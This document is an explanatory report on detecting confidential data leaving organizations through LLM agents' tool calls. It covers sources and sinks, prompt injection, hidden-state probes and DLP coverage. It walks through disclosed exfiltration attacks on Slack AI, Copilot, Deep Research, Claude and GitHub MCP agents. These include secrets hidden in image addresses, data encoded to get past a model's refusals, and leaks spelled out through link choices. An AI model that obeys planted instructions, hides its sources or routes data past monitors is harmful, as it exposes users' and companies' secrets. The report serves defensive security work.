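# Monitoring LLM agents' tool calls for confidential data leaving an organization

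## What counts as an agent sending confidential data outside?

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a file reader or an email program and reading what they return before it takes the next step. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, calendars and document stores so the agents can answer emails, write reports and arrange meetings. The same access lets an agent pass confidential data to someone with no right to it. This can happen because an attacker planted instructions in something the agent read, or because the agent misjudged what to share.

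Engineers have three main ways to catch such a leak. Data loss prevention inspects outgoing content and blocks or logs whatever matches a rule. Information flow control follows data from its origin. Its best-known technique, taint tracking, marks data on entry, copies the mark to everything computed from that data, and checks for the mark wherever data can leave. A newer approach, still being researched, uses signals from the model, either the numbers it computes while producing its output or its choice of tools. It is an open question whether those signals could do for agents what taint tracking does for ordinary programs, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a leak.

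### The agent loop

At each turn, the model receives a context, a text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything gathered so far. The model then writes a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Surrounding software carries out the call and appends the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. In the standard loop described in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), this repeats until the model's output contains no tool request.

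Suppose a company's assistant has three tools. `read_file` opens documents and stored emails, `fetch_url` loads a web page, and `send_email` sends a message. While working through an employee's correspondence, the assistant reads a confidential board memo that gives the price of a planned sale as $42 million, then an email from an outside supplier. Its context now contains the employee's request, the confidential memo, and text written by someone outside the company.

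Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the software joins all these texts into one sequence of tokens (word pieces), and that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. The assistant has all three, as would almost any agent that handles email.

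In ordinary software, the programming language, its types and the access controls limit where a value can go. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that data in an agent can flow from any input to any output. When the assistant writes to the supplier, anything in the memo can affect any part of the message.

### Sources, sinks and the boundary

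A source is a place from which data enters the agent's context, such as a mailbox, a file, or a web page. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, to mean a way for an attacker to influence the system. A sink is a tool call or other output through which data can reach someone else. Tool routing is the agent's choice of which tool to call and where to send the data in the call's arguments.

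Kim and colleagues sort tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something in the world, but this division doesn't match the one between sources and sinks. `fetch_url`, for example, is both a source and a sink. It retrieves a page, but to do so it must send the page's address to somebody's server, and an address can carry text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the resulting attack, in which the attacker induces the model to request an address containing private data, then reads the data in the server's log. The request may run in the background, for instance to load an image, while the visible chat contains nothing sensitive.

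Whether a data flow is a leak depends on who receives the data. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) defines leaks this way for a test set of office and household tasks. Each sensitive fact *f* has an allow-set *A(f)*, the set of people entitled to know it, and a leak occurs when *f* reaches a recipient outside *A(f)*. Reading *f* is not in itself a violation. Under this definition, the organizational boundary differs for each piece of data, because it separates the recipients entitled to that data from everyone else.

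An agent can therefore leak confidential data through an internal tool. In one of their scenarios, an agent scheduled a termination meeting, and the calendar event showed the employee about to be dismissed a plan to revoke credentials. A recipient outside the company can also be authorized to receive some data. In another scenario, a plant sitter should receive the user's door code but not their medical news. In the sale example, the outside bank advising the company needs to know the price, while most of the company's own staff have no right to know it.

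Whether it is appropriate to share data depends on the purpose as well as the recipient's identity. This idea goes back to *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), which argued that a flow of information is proper when it follows the norms of its context. For example, a colleague in finance may receive the $42 million figure to prepare the accounts, but should not receive it in a note explaining why a lunch was rescheduled.

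*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 125 workplace tasks in which an agent had to pass on some of the entries it found and withhold others. Agents generally leaked less in messages to outsiders than in messages within the company. GPT-4.1, for example, disclosed about 21% of the sensitive entries when writing to superiors and 2.4% when writing to external parties. A monitor that checked only for outside addresses would miss much of this leakage. When several agents share the work, they can also leak data in messages to each other. *AgentLeak* (2026) reports privacy violations at a rate of 68.8% in messages between agents, against 27.2% in final outputs.

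Someone still has to decide who may receive which data. In the tests by Staab and colleagues, the allow-sets are defined in advance and hidden from the agent. A company has nothing so complete, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the relevant norms may be hard to identify beforehand when one agent works across many settings at once. This limits every kind of monitor, because even certainty that the price went to a particular address would not establish whether the owner of that address may have it.

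### How planted instructions become a leak

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means that only authorized parties can access information, from integrity, which means that unauthorized parties cannot alter data or steer what a system does. Indirect prompt injection is primarily a failure of integrity. An attacker puts instructions into content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. Greshake and colleagues gave an early account of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on synthetic applications and Bing Chat. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the failure to a problem of authority, in which the text influences the agent although its source has no right to direct it.

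If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the sale price and the assistant follows it, the loss of integrity has caused a loss of confidentiality. The attacker didn't need access to the memo because the assistant already had it.

Either failure can also occur alone. Planted text might make the assistant send the supplier's catalogue to all staff, which is a nuisance but reveals nothing confidential. Agents can also leak data when there is no attacker. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on everyday requests with no attacker present, and 12 of them disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios. Goel and Gurevych had searched for scenarios likely to provoke disclosure, so the result is a poor guide to how often agents leak in normal use. Still, it shows that a perfect defence against injection would leave much of the problem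 unsolved. A smaller trial by Staab and colleagues supports this conclusion. It recorded 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, and 67 of them came on steps where the agent had done what the user asked.

### Three ways for one price to get out

The $42 million can leave the company in forms that differ greatly in how hard they are to catch.

The simplest leak is a copy of confidential data in an outgoing message. The employee asks the assistant to tell the supplier that orders will pause until summer. The assistant's email adds a helpful explanation that mentions "the $42 million sale". This leak needs no attacker, and searching the email for the figure would find it.

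A paraphrase is a harder case. The supplier's email contains a planted instruction to look up delivery terms on the supplier's site and include the size of any pending deal in the search. The assistant calls `fetch_url` with an address ending in "a-little-over-forty-million". The address contains neither the number 42 nor any sentence from the memo, but the supplier reads the approximate size of the deal in its server log.

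In the hardest case, the arguments of the tool call contain no trace of the secret. Suppose a supplier's email says that customers with a deal above $40 million should open the large-account brochure, and all others the standard one. Both pages are public, and their addresses look harmless. When the assistant opens the large-account brochure, the supplier learns that the deal exceeds $40 million. Software security researchers call this an implicit flow, meaning that the program's choice of action reveals the secret.

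One such choice reveals only a yes or no, but several together can reveal an exact figure. If the supplier knows that the price is a whole number of millions from 1 to 64, six choices that each halve the remaining range will identify it, since 2⁶ = 64. There is little evidence on leaks of this kind. Kim and colleagues, whose literature search ran to October 2025, list the sequence and timing of an agent's calls as possible side channels but knew of no study of attacks through these channels in agents. Staab and colleagues describe how a calendar edit right after a confidential email arrives could reveal the email's contents to an observer, but their benchmark does not test for this.

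### Four events a monitor might detect

"Detecting a leak" can mean detecting that the agent read hostile text, obeyed that text, used a secret, or sent the secret out. The table shows which of these four events occurred in each of five runs of the assistant.

| What the assistant does | Read hostile text | Obeyed it | Used the secret | Sent it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes the supplier's email and ignores the planted request | yes | no | no | no |
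| Sends the supplier's catalogue to all staff, as the planted text asks | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reads the memo and tells the finance director what the sale would do to the budget | no | no | yes | no |
| Mentions the price in a reply to an honest supplier | no | no | yes | yes |
| Opens the large-account brochure because the price exceeds $40 million | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An alarm for hostile text would go off in the first run, where no harm follows, but not in the fourth, where the price leaks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats hostile text entering the context as only the first stage of an attack, with later stages determining whether the attacker gains anything. Researchers can measure the first stage separately. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels a moment in a run as positive when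 the latest tool result contains an injected attack, whether or not the agent then complies.

In a well-designed test, an agent's tool calls show whether it obeyed a planted instruction. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) gives each planted instruction its own target, such as a particular email address or file path, and an action that differs from the one that completes the user's task. A call aimed at that target is therefore good evidence that the agent followed the attacker's instruction.

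Use of a secret is the hardest of the four to observe. A log of the run shows that the memo was in the context when the assistant called `fetch_url`, but not whether the memo affected the call. A sensible justification for the call would not settle this either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The assistant might have had a good reason to open the large-account brochure and still have opened it because of the price. Taint tracking is meant to detect this kind of dependence, so a signal that reveals only hostile text could not replace it, however accurate the signal is.

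### Hidden states, probes and their errors

As a language model processes its context, it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token at every layer. These vectors are called hidden states, or activations. They hold the information the model has computed about the text so far, which could in principle include the fact that an instruction came from a stranger or that confidential data is about to leave the organization.

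A probe is a small classifier that tries to extract a particular fact from a model's hidden state. The linear probe that Dong and colleagues use takes a hidden state **h**, multiplies each of its numbers by a learned weight, and adds the results and a constant: *z* = **w**·**h** + *b*. A standard function then converts *z* into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers set the weights by training on labeled examples, and the labels determine what the probe measures. If they mark exposure to hostile text, the probe estimates exposure, not leakage. Dong and colleagues take the hidden state just before the model writes its first output token, so the score is ready before any tool call exists. Only someone with access to the model's internals can compute it.

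An example with seven tool calls, three of them leaks, shows how to grade a probe. The probe scores the leaks 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the harmless calls 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With an alarm at 0.5 and above, it catches two of the three leaks and flags one of the four harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm and still catches two leaks. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three leaks but also flags the one harmless call.

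Most papers report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random leak scores higher than a random harmless call, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a leak and a harmless call. The leak scores higher in every pair except the one where it scores 0.4 and the harmless call scores 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

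A detector with a high AUROC can still be nearly useless as an alarm if leaks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of leaks with a false-positive rate of 1%, and an agent makes 10,000 calls a day, ten of which are leaks. The detector raises nine true alarms and about a hundred false ones. In the strictest test that Dong and colleagues ran on one of their models, GLM-5.2, positive cases made up 24.5% of the data. At that share, about 97% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, but its AUROC would be unchanged.

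The choice of harmless test cases also matters. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* sets its false-positive rate using runs that contain no attack, which is reasonable for a study of injection. For a leak detector, the informative cases are harmless actions that resemble leaks, such as the email that sends the price to the company's own bank. That email contains the same secret as a leak and goes to an outside address, and it is harmless only because the bank is allowed to have the price.

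## How has confidential data left through agents' tools?

Since 2024, security researchers have extracted confidential data from assistants made by Slack, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Anthropic, among others. Nearly all the published cases are attacks that researchers demonstrated and reported to the vendor. They show how data can leave and which safeguards failed to stop it.

### Links and images in an answer

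An assistant can leak data without sending anything itself. If its answer includes a web address containing a secret, whoever owns that address receives the secret when the user clicks the link or the browser loads it automatically.

Slack AI answers questions using a company's Slack messages. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described an attack that could steal an API key, which works like a password between programs, from a private channel where a developer had stored it. The attacker posted the injected prompt in a public channel that they had created and nobody else had joined. Slack AI searches public channels whether or not the user belongs to them, so when the developer asked for the key, it retrieved both the key and the attacker's message. It answered with a false error message and a link to log in again. The link's address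 contained the key, and clicking it would send the key to the attacker.

Channel permissions kept the attacker out of the private channel, but Slack AI could read it on the developer's behalf. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but it cited only the developer's own message, so the only record of the answer's sources was wrong. Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and said that searching public channels was intended behaviour. Slack (2024) deployed a patch on August 20, the day the research became public, and reported no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

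EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let any outsider extract confidential data by sending an employee an email, without the employee clicking anything. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and Teams chats, and anything it retrieved could leak. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that Copilot would retrieve the email while answering an ordinary question and follow the instructions in it. It would then put the most sensitive detail in its context into the address of an image, and the employee's browser would send that detail out by trying to load the image.

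Four safeguards failed:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the email was phrased as a request to its human reader and never mentioned AI.
- A filter removed external links from answers but missed some ways of writing them.
- The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains would fetch any address it received.
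- Copilot normally names the emails it has used, but this email contained an instruction not to mention it.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that the first working attack was in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. They call the attack a real-world exploit because it worked on a widely used product. It was still a demonstration, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Ravia argues that the clearest warning sign was an email from outside the organization directing the model to data inside it. A classifier that checks only an email's wording can't detect that relationship.

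Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, described a similar route through the search page of Copilot's enterprise version. The data again came from mail, calendars and company files. This time the untrusted text was in a link. The search query in its address contained instructions, which Copilot carried out when an employee clicked the link. Microsoft's safeguard turned image code in an answer into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had requested the image. The approved image domains included Bing, whose image search passed the request on to the attacker's server. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes the attack as a research demonstration.

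Restricting products to approved domains has failed to prevent leaks in other cases too. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes an attack on the email program Superhuman, which accepted images from a Google domain. That domain also hosted Google Forms, which would store whatever a request contained, including text from the user's other emails. Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building customer-service and sales agents, still had a domain on its trusted list after the domain's registration had lapsed. Researchers registered the domain and received data about sales leads. Superhuman issued a fix, and Salesforce corrected its list and stopped its agent from writing links to untrusted domains.

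### Web requests by the agent

OpenAI's Deep Research agent browses the web and, with the user's permission, reads a Gmail inbox to prepare a report. In 2025, Radware's *ShadowLeak* showed how an outside attacker could make the agent send personal details from the inbox to a server of their choice. The source was a message from human resources containing an employee's name and address. The untrusted text was another email, with instructions that formatting could hide from a person. The sink was the agent's browsing tool.

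The first attempts failed because of the model's safety training. It rejected a direct request to send personal data as malicious, and later refused to put readable personal data in a web address. It complied when the instructions told it to encode the data first, supposedly for security. Encoding also hides the data from a simple filter that searches outgoing text for names and addresses. The employer's network controls would not have detected the request, because it came from OpenAI's servers. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

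Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a comparable flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The data came from accounts the user had connected to Copilot, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. The untrusted text was a prompt inside a link. Copilot should have waited for the user to press Enter, but an undocumented setting in the link made the prompt run immediately. Copilot then collected the data and requested a web address that contained it. This request looked like normal traffic because Copilot often fetches pages to summarize them. Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence of exploitation.

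In SearchLeak and the main CoSnitch attack, the attacker's text reached the model as the user's own request. A detector trained to find planted instructions in tool results, like Dong and colleagues' probe, would be checking the wrong part of the model's input.

In July 2026, Willison described an attack on Anthropic's Claude that leaked data from its memory of earlier conversations through the links it chose to open. Anthropic had prevented Claude's web tool from opening addresses that the model composed, so an attacker couldn't have it attach a secret to a link. But the tool could follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul set up a site with links arranged by letter and text telling Claude to find its user's profile one letter at a time. The links Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on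 pages it has opened.

This demonstration resembles the example in which the assistant's choice of brochure reveals the size of a deal, but it is easier for a monitor to detect because the addresses contained letters of the secret. If the pages had arbitrary names instead, the choices would carry the same information, but the addresses would reveal nothing to anyone who didn't know the code.

### Email, uploads and public posts

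In April 2026, the security company Capsule Security disclosed flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce and in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), untrusted text in form fields could make the agents email out customer data and sales leads. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that data left even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the attack.

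Microsoft patched its flaw in January 2026. Salesforce fixed the reported scenario and made human confirmation the default for actions by email, according to Claw Times. Salesforce's earlier fix had blocked leaks through images, but text from public forms still reached the agent, and the later attack sent data out by another route.

Accounts differ on whether anyone used these flaws to steal data. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated summary, lists them as exploited in practice. Microsoft's status for the Copilot Studio flaw, which STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) reproduces, is "Not Exploited". Microsoft's entry is the better evidence, and the summary may describe the researchers' tests as thefts.

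An email can also leak data when its recipient is entitled to everything in it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that these messages could contain images from outside servers. If planted instructions led the agent to write such a message, opening it could give the attacker links for downloading the user's OneDrive files without a login. The approval rule for sending email did not cover what happened when the user opened a message.

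Anthropic's Claude Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a list of domains that included Anthropic's own. PromptArmor built an attack that gave the agent a key to the attacker's Anthropic account and had it upload the user's files to that account through the permitted domain. Both Cowork attacks were demonstrations, and Willison mentions no fix for either.

Data can also leave through a public post, as Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated on repositories set up for the purpose. The agent had access to a user's code on GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The untrusted text was an issue, or bug report, that anyone could file on the user's public repository. When the user asked the agent to look through the open issues, it read the user's private repositories. It then published details from them, including the user's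 salary and plans to move to South America, in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read.

Claude Desktop, the program running the agent, asks users to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. It also argues that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching its server, because each call was legitimate and the harm came from their combination. It mainly proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and keys. This blocks a common way to steal credentials, but it would probably have missed the salary in the demonstration, which doesn't look like a credential.

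### When the tool itself leaks

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported a leak caused by a tool's own code. The attacks described so far all worked by influencing the model, but here the model read no hostile text. A software package called postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service, and its author had added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to the author's own address. The source was whatever the agent put in its emails, and the sink was the extra recipient. Earlier versions had worked normally, so checking the package only at installation gave no protection. The author removed it from the public registry after the discovery, but copies already installed could continue to leak email.

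This counts as a theft because working code took messages from real users. Suppose the assistant in the sale example used such a package to email the $42 million price to the company's bank. The user's request, the model's reasoning and the recipient in its tool call would all be proper. The model's hidden states would contain no sign of the leak, because the model had no information about it. Only a monitor placed after the tool, where the email enters the network or the mail service, could detect the second recipient.

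The channels differ in what a record of the agent's activity would contain.

| Channel | Cases | What the record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Link or image in an answer | Slack AI, EchoLeak, SearchLeak | An address containing the secret, in the answer and not in a tool call |
| Web request | ShadowLeak, CoSnitch, Claude's web tool | An address with encoded data, or a series of chosen links |
| Email | Copilot Studio, Agentforce, Copilot Cowork | A message to a stranger or, in Copilot Cowork, to the user |
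| Upload to an allowed domain | Claude Cowork | A file sent to an approved domain, under someone else's account |
| Public post | GitHub | Private data in a post to the user's own public repository |
| Copying by the tool | postmark-mcp | A normal email to the intended recipient |

### How common are attacks, and how often do they work?

Published cases are a poor guide to how often data leaks this way, because researchers report the attacks that succeed, and several of the companies that found these flaws sell protection against them. The lack of known thefts is weaker evidence than it seems that thefts are rare, since many of these leaks resemble normal activity and could go unnoticed.

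Ordinary businesses, not just researchers, plant instructions for other people's assistants. Microsoft found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries that were meant to bias assistants' recommendations, for instance when a manager asks which supplier to choose. These prompts give little indication of how many people are trying to steal data.

In a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in settings that included tool calling, coding and computer use. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer to the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

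Radware's 100% success rate against Deep Research measures something different from these figures. Radware repeatedly tested one refined email after several earlier versions had failed, while the competition's rate averages over every attempt, including the clumsy ones. For a company under attack, the more useful number is the chance that a persistent attacker eventually finds something that works. This is why Willison calls 99% protection a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and vendors may block them, so this is only a rough illustration.

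### Leaks without an attacker

An agent may also disclose data simply because it has the data at hand. *AgentDAM*, a 2025 benchmark by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, tests for this on working copies of websites, including a shopping site, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. Each task gives the agent a request and private background material, some of it needed for the task and some of it sensitive and irrelevant. The agent should use only what the task requires, a principle called data minimization. A second language model reads the agent's actions and judges whether the agent entered irrelevant sensitive information into the site.

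In the sale example, such a test might give the assistant a long email thread and ask it to post a question about delivery times on the supplier's forum. The thread mentions the sale, but the assistant doesn't need to mention it to ask the question. The assistant fails if it explains in the post that it is asking "because of the upcoming sale".

Data minimization is stricter than the allow-sets that Staab and colleagues use. It forbids mentioning the price in an email about parking to the company's bank, even though the bank is allowed to know it. *CI-Work* applies a similar test to office tasks. Those tasks also require some disclosure, so an agent can't do well by refusing to share anything.

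One defence Radware recommends is to monitor whether an agent's actions still match the user's original goal. This could catch Deep Research sending an employee's address to a stranger's server, since the user didn't ask for that. It would be much less useful against unprovoked leaks, such as when an assistant answers a supplier as requested but includes confidential information in the reply.

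## What do data loss prevention and outbound restrictions catch?

Administrators configure data loss prevention (DLP) products with rules that specify what to look for, where to look, and whether to log a match, warn the user or block the transfer. Companies adopted these products to supervise people copying, pasting and sending things. Microsoft Purview, which covers Microsoft's office software, now also has rules for AI assistants and agents, and Microsoft documents what those rules don't cover.

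### How DLP recognizes confidential data

The simplest method searches for data in a fixed format. A rule for payment cards looks for 16 digits, then applies a checksum, a calculation that valid card numbers satisfy. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. For the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, giving 30, so it passes. One random number in ten also passes, so if 10,000 emails each contained a random 16-digit order number, about 1,000 would trigger the rule. Many rules therefore also require a word such as "card" or "expires" nearby.

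The $42 million sale price has no checksum that a detector could verify. An administrator could write a custom rule for the figure, but would have to know the price in advance, and the rule would also match any other deal of that size.

Exact data matching compares outgoing text with a company's own records. The company converts each protected value into a hash, a code that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and gives the scanner the hashes instead of the records. The scanner finds strings that could be protected values, such as customer numbers, then hashes them and looks them up. Requiring two values from the same record, such as a customer number and a surname, reduces accidental matches. Small differences in format prevent a match unless the software first converts values to a standard form. For example, "42,000,000" and "$42 million" have different hashes.

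Document fingerprinting works on ordinary prose. In one common version, the software hashes every run of five consecutive words in a protected document and counts how many of those runs appear in outgoing text. An 800-word memo has 796 such runs. Pasting half the memo into an email would produce hundreds of matches, while copying a ten-word sentence would produce six, less than 1% of the total. The four-word phrase "the $42 million sale" would produce none by itself.

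A trained classifier learns from examples of a category, such as contracts or merger documents, and scores new text by its resemblance to them. It is more likely than the other methods to recognize a paraphrase, because it doesn't depend on particular words. But it scores text by topic, so an email saying that the sale is on schedule might score as high as one that reveals the price. A short web address also contains little text for it to score.

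Sensitivity labels let DLP software identify confidential files without reading the text. An employee or an automatic rule labels a memo "Confidential", and the software checks the label. This works however the memo is worded, until somebody takes the text out of the file. Bertram (2026), in *Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites*, explains that when an employee pastes text into a browser, Purview checks the text on the clipboard and ignores the classification of the file it came from. Taint tracking would have kept the label attached to the text.

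A product's error rates depend on a company's data and rules, so its list of detectors is a poor guide to how many leaks it will catch. A useful test for agents would send the same secret copied, paraphrased and encoded, mix in harmless messages that resemble each version, and count the errors for each version separately.

### Where the checks run

On an employee's computer, DLP software can detect pasted text and file uploads. Microsoft gives the example of blocking someone from pasting card numbers into ChatGPT, or showing a warning that they can override. But Bertram quotes Microsoft as saying that exact data matching, trained classifiers and credential detectors don't trigger on a paste, even when an administrator has configured them correctly. Pasted text can therefore be checked only for patterns and keywords, which are weak at catching paraphrased text.

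Purview's device checks now also cover file transfers over FTP and SFTP, according to Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a specialist's monthly roundup. Microsoft applies device checks to agents that run on its Cloud PCs, which are Windows computers hosted in its data centres, but the checks would not cover an agent running on another provider's servers.

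A mail gateway inspects messages as they leave the company's mail system. Its rules can depend on the recipient, for example by allowing the sale price to go to the company's bank and blocking it for everyone else. It can't inspect email that an agent sends through an outside service.

A network proxy relays web traffic and can inspect it if the company has arranged to decrypt it. A Microsoft change log reposted by Devicebase describes a preview of Purview's network checks for AI apps that a customer's organization doesn't manage. The preview covered only files, so it would have missed a secret inside a web address. Requests from an agent hosted elsewhere don't pass through the company's proxy at all, as the attack on Deep Research showed.

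Cloud services can check files when someone stores or shares them. The last place to check is the assistant itself, before it processes a prompt or carries out a tool call. Anthropic added such a check to the enterprise version of Claude in August 2026. Anthropic sends the conversation to a security server that the customer controls and waits for the server to allow or deny the request. In some organizations, a second check happens after the model writes a tool call and before the call runs. In the sale example, this would be the right time to inspect an email or a web address.

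*Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the layer works with existing DLP servers and has a trial mode that allows everything. Mint Security points out that because the server also receives the results of earlier tool calls, it can examine a hostile email before the model acts on it, which a scanner of only the user's messages couldn't do. The server can only allow or block a whole request, so it can't remove one figure and let the rest through. Teleskope, a data-security vendor, notes that the model's responses aren't inspected. An answer could therefore still leak a secret in an image's address, as in EchoLeak.

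### What Purview does when something matches

Microsoft says a Purview rule can stop Microsoft 365 Copilot from answering, or just from searching the web, when a user types a card number or another listed type of data into a prompt. If only the web search is blocked, Copilot can still answer from internal data. Both options check only the text the user typed. In the sale example, the employee asks about delivery terms and the price comes from the memo, so such a rule wouldn't be triggered.

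Another rule stops Copilot from using the content of files and emails that carry a particular label, though Copilot may still list them among its sources. The rule covers files stored in Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive services and emails sent since the start of 2025, but not calendar invitations. Encrypted-file permissions are a separate, stricter control. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, explains that if a file's encryption withholds the right to extract text, Copilot can't read the file anywhere, but people can't copy from it either.

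Purview doesn't scan the memo if an employee uploads it directly into a prompt. The roundup's December edition, *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, says this gap will remain until Microsoft releases a preview it has announced. Unlabeled files are another gap. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a rule, expected in January 2027, to keep them out of Copilot Cowork's answers if Purview has already classified their content as sensitive. Even an existing rule may not block anything, since Microsoft initially runs its default Copilot policy in a simulation mode that only logs matches.

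In early 2026, the rule for labelled emails failed when a coding error let Copilot Chat use confidential messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders (Office365ITPros, *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026). Customers reported the error on January 21, Microsoft's advisory is dated February 3, and a fix was reaching customers by February 10. When Office365ITPros tested the rule after the fix, Copilot found a confidential email but withheld its contents.

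OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the fault led to privacy breaches, but Microsoft said in a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* that access controls remained intact. Microsoft's version fits the known facts better. Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it, and these were that person's own folders, so the fault doesn't show that anyone read mail they couldn't already open. But confidential text could still reach the model despite a policy against it, and an agent with the same fault and the ability to send email could then send that text outside the organization.

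### Which agents Purview covers

Coverage depends on the product used to build the agent. The table follows Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types*. "Classification" means Purview detects sensitive data in prompts and responses but doesn't block it.

| Agents | DLP rules | Sensitivity labels | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot; agents registered with Entra, Microsoft's identity system | yes | yes | auditing, insider-risk alerts |
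| Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry | yes | yes | auditing, classification, insider-risk alerts |
| Channel Agent in Teams | yes | yes | auditing, classification |
| Security Copilot, Copilot in Fabric, Facilitator | no | no | auditing, classification |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | no | no | auditing, classification, insider-risk alerts |
| Claude Enterprise | no | no | auditing |

Where data loss prevention is unavailable, Microsoft advises customers to rely on detection and accept the remaining risk. For Claude, it suggests network controls or another Microsoft security product.

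A yes in the table may cover only some of an agent's actions. Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for managing agents, supports both DLP and auditing, but Microsoft lists different interactions for each. Auditing covers exchanges between agents and people, between agents, and between agents and tools. DLP can block exchanges between agents and people in Teams, email and the file services. Based on that description, Purview would log a call to `fetch_url`, but its DLP rules for the agent wouldn't stop it.

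According to Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture*, an administrator has to add each new agent to existing policies, whereas a new employee usually comes under them by joining a group. An agent left out can run for months without DLP, with no alert about the omission. Microsoft (2026) says that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May, so even a low rate of omission would leave many agents uncovered.

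Microsoft's products differ in whether content that agents create from labelled files keeps the label. If Cowork writes a Word document or an email based on a labelled file, Microsoft says the new item inherits the label, or the highest-priority one if there were several sources, and the user can then change it. Content from Agent 365 doesn't inherit labels. An email about the sale could therefore carry a "Confidential" label that a mail gateway could act on if Cowork wrote it, but no label if an Agent 365 agent did.

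### The three leaks of the sale price

Applying each method to the three leaks gives the following results. They follow from how the methods work and aren't measurements of any product.

| Method | "The $42 million sale" in an email | "a-little-over-forty-million" in a web address | Opening the large-account brochure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern or keyword | caught by a custom rule for the figure | missed | missed |
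| Exact data matching | caught if the records hold the figure in a matching form | missed | missed |
| Document fingerprint | missed | missed | missed |
| Trained classifier | possibly caught | probably missed | missed |
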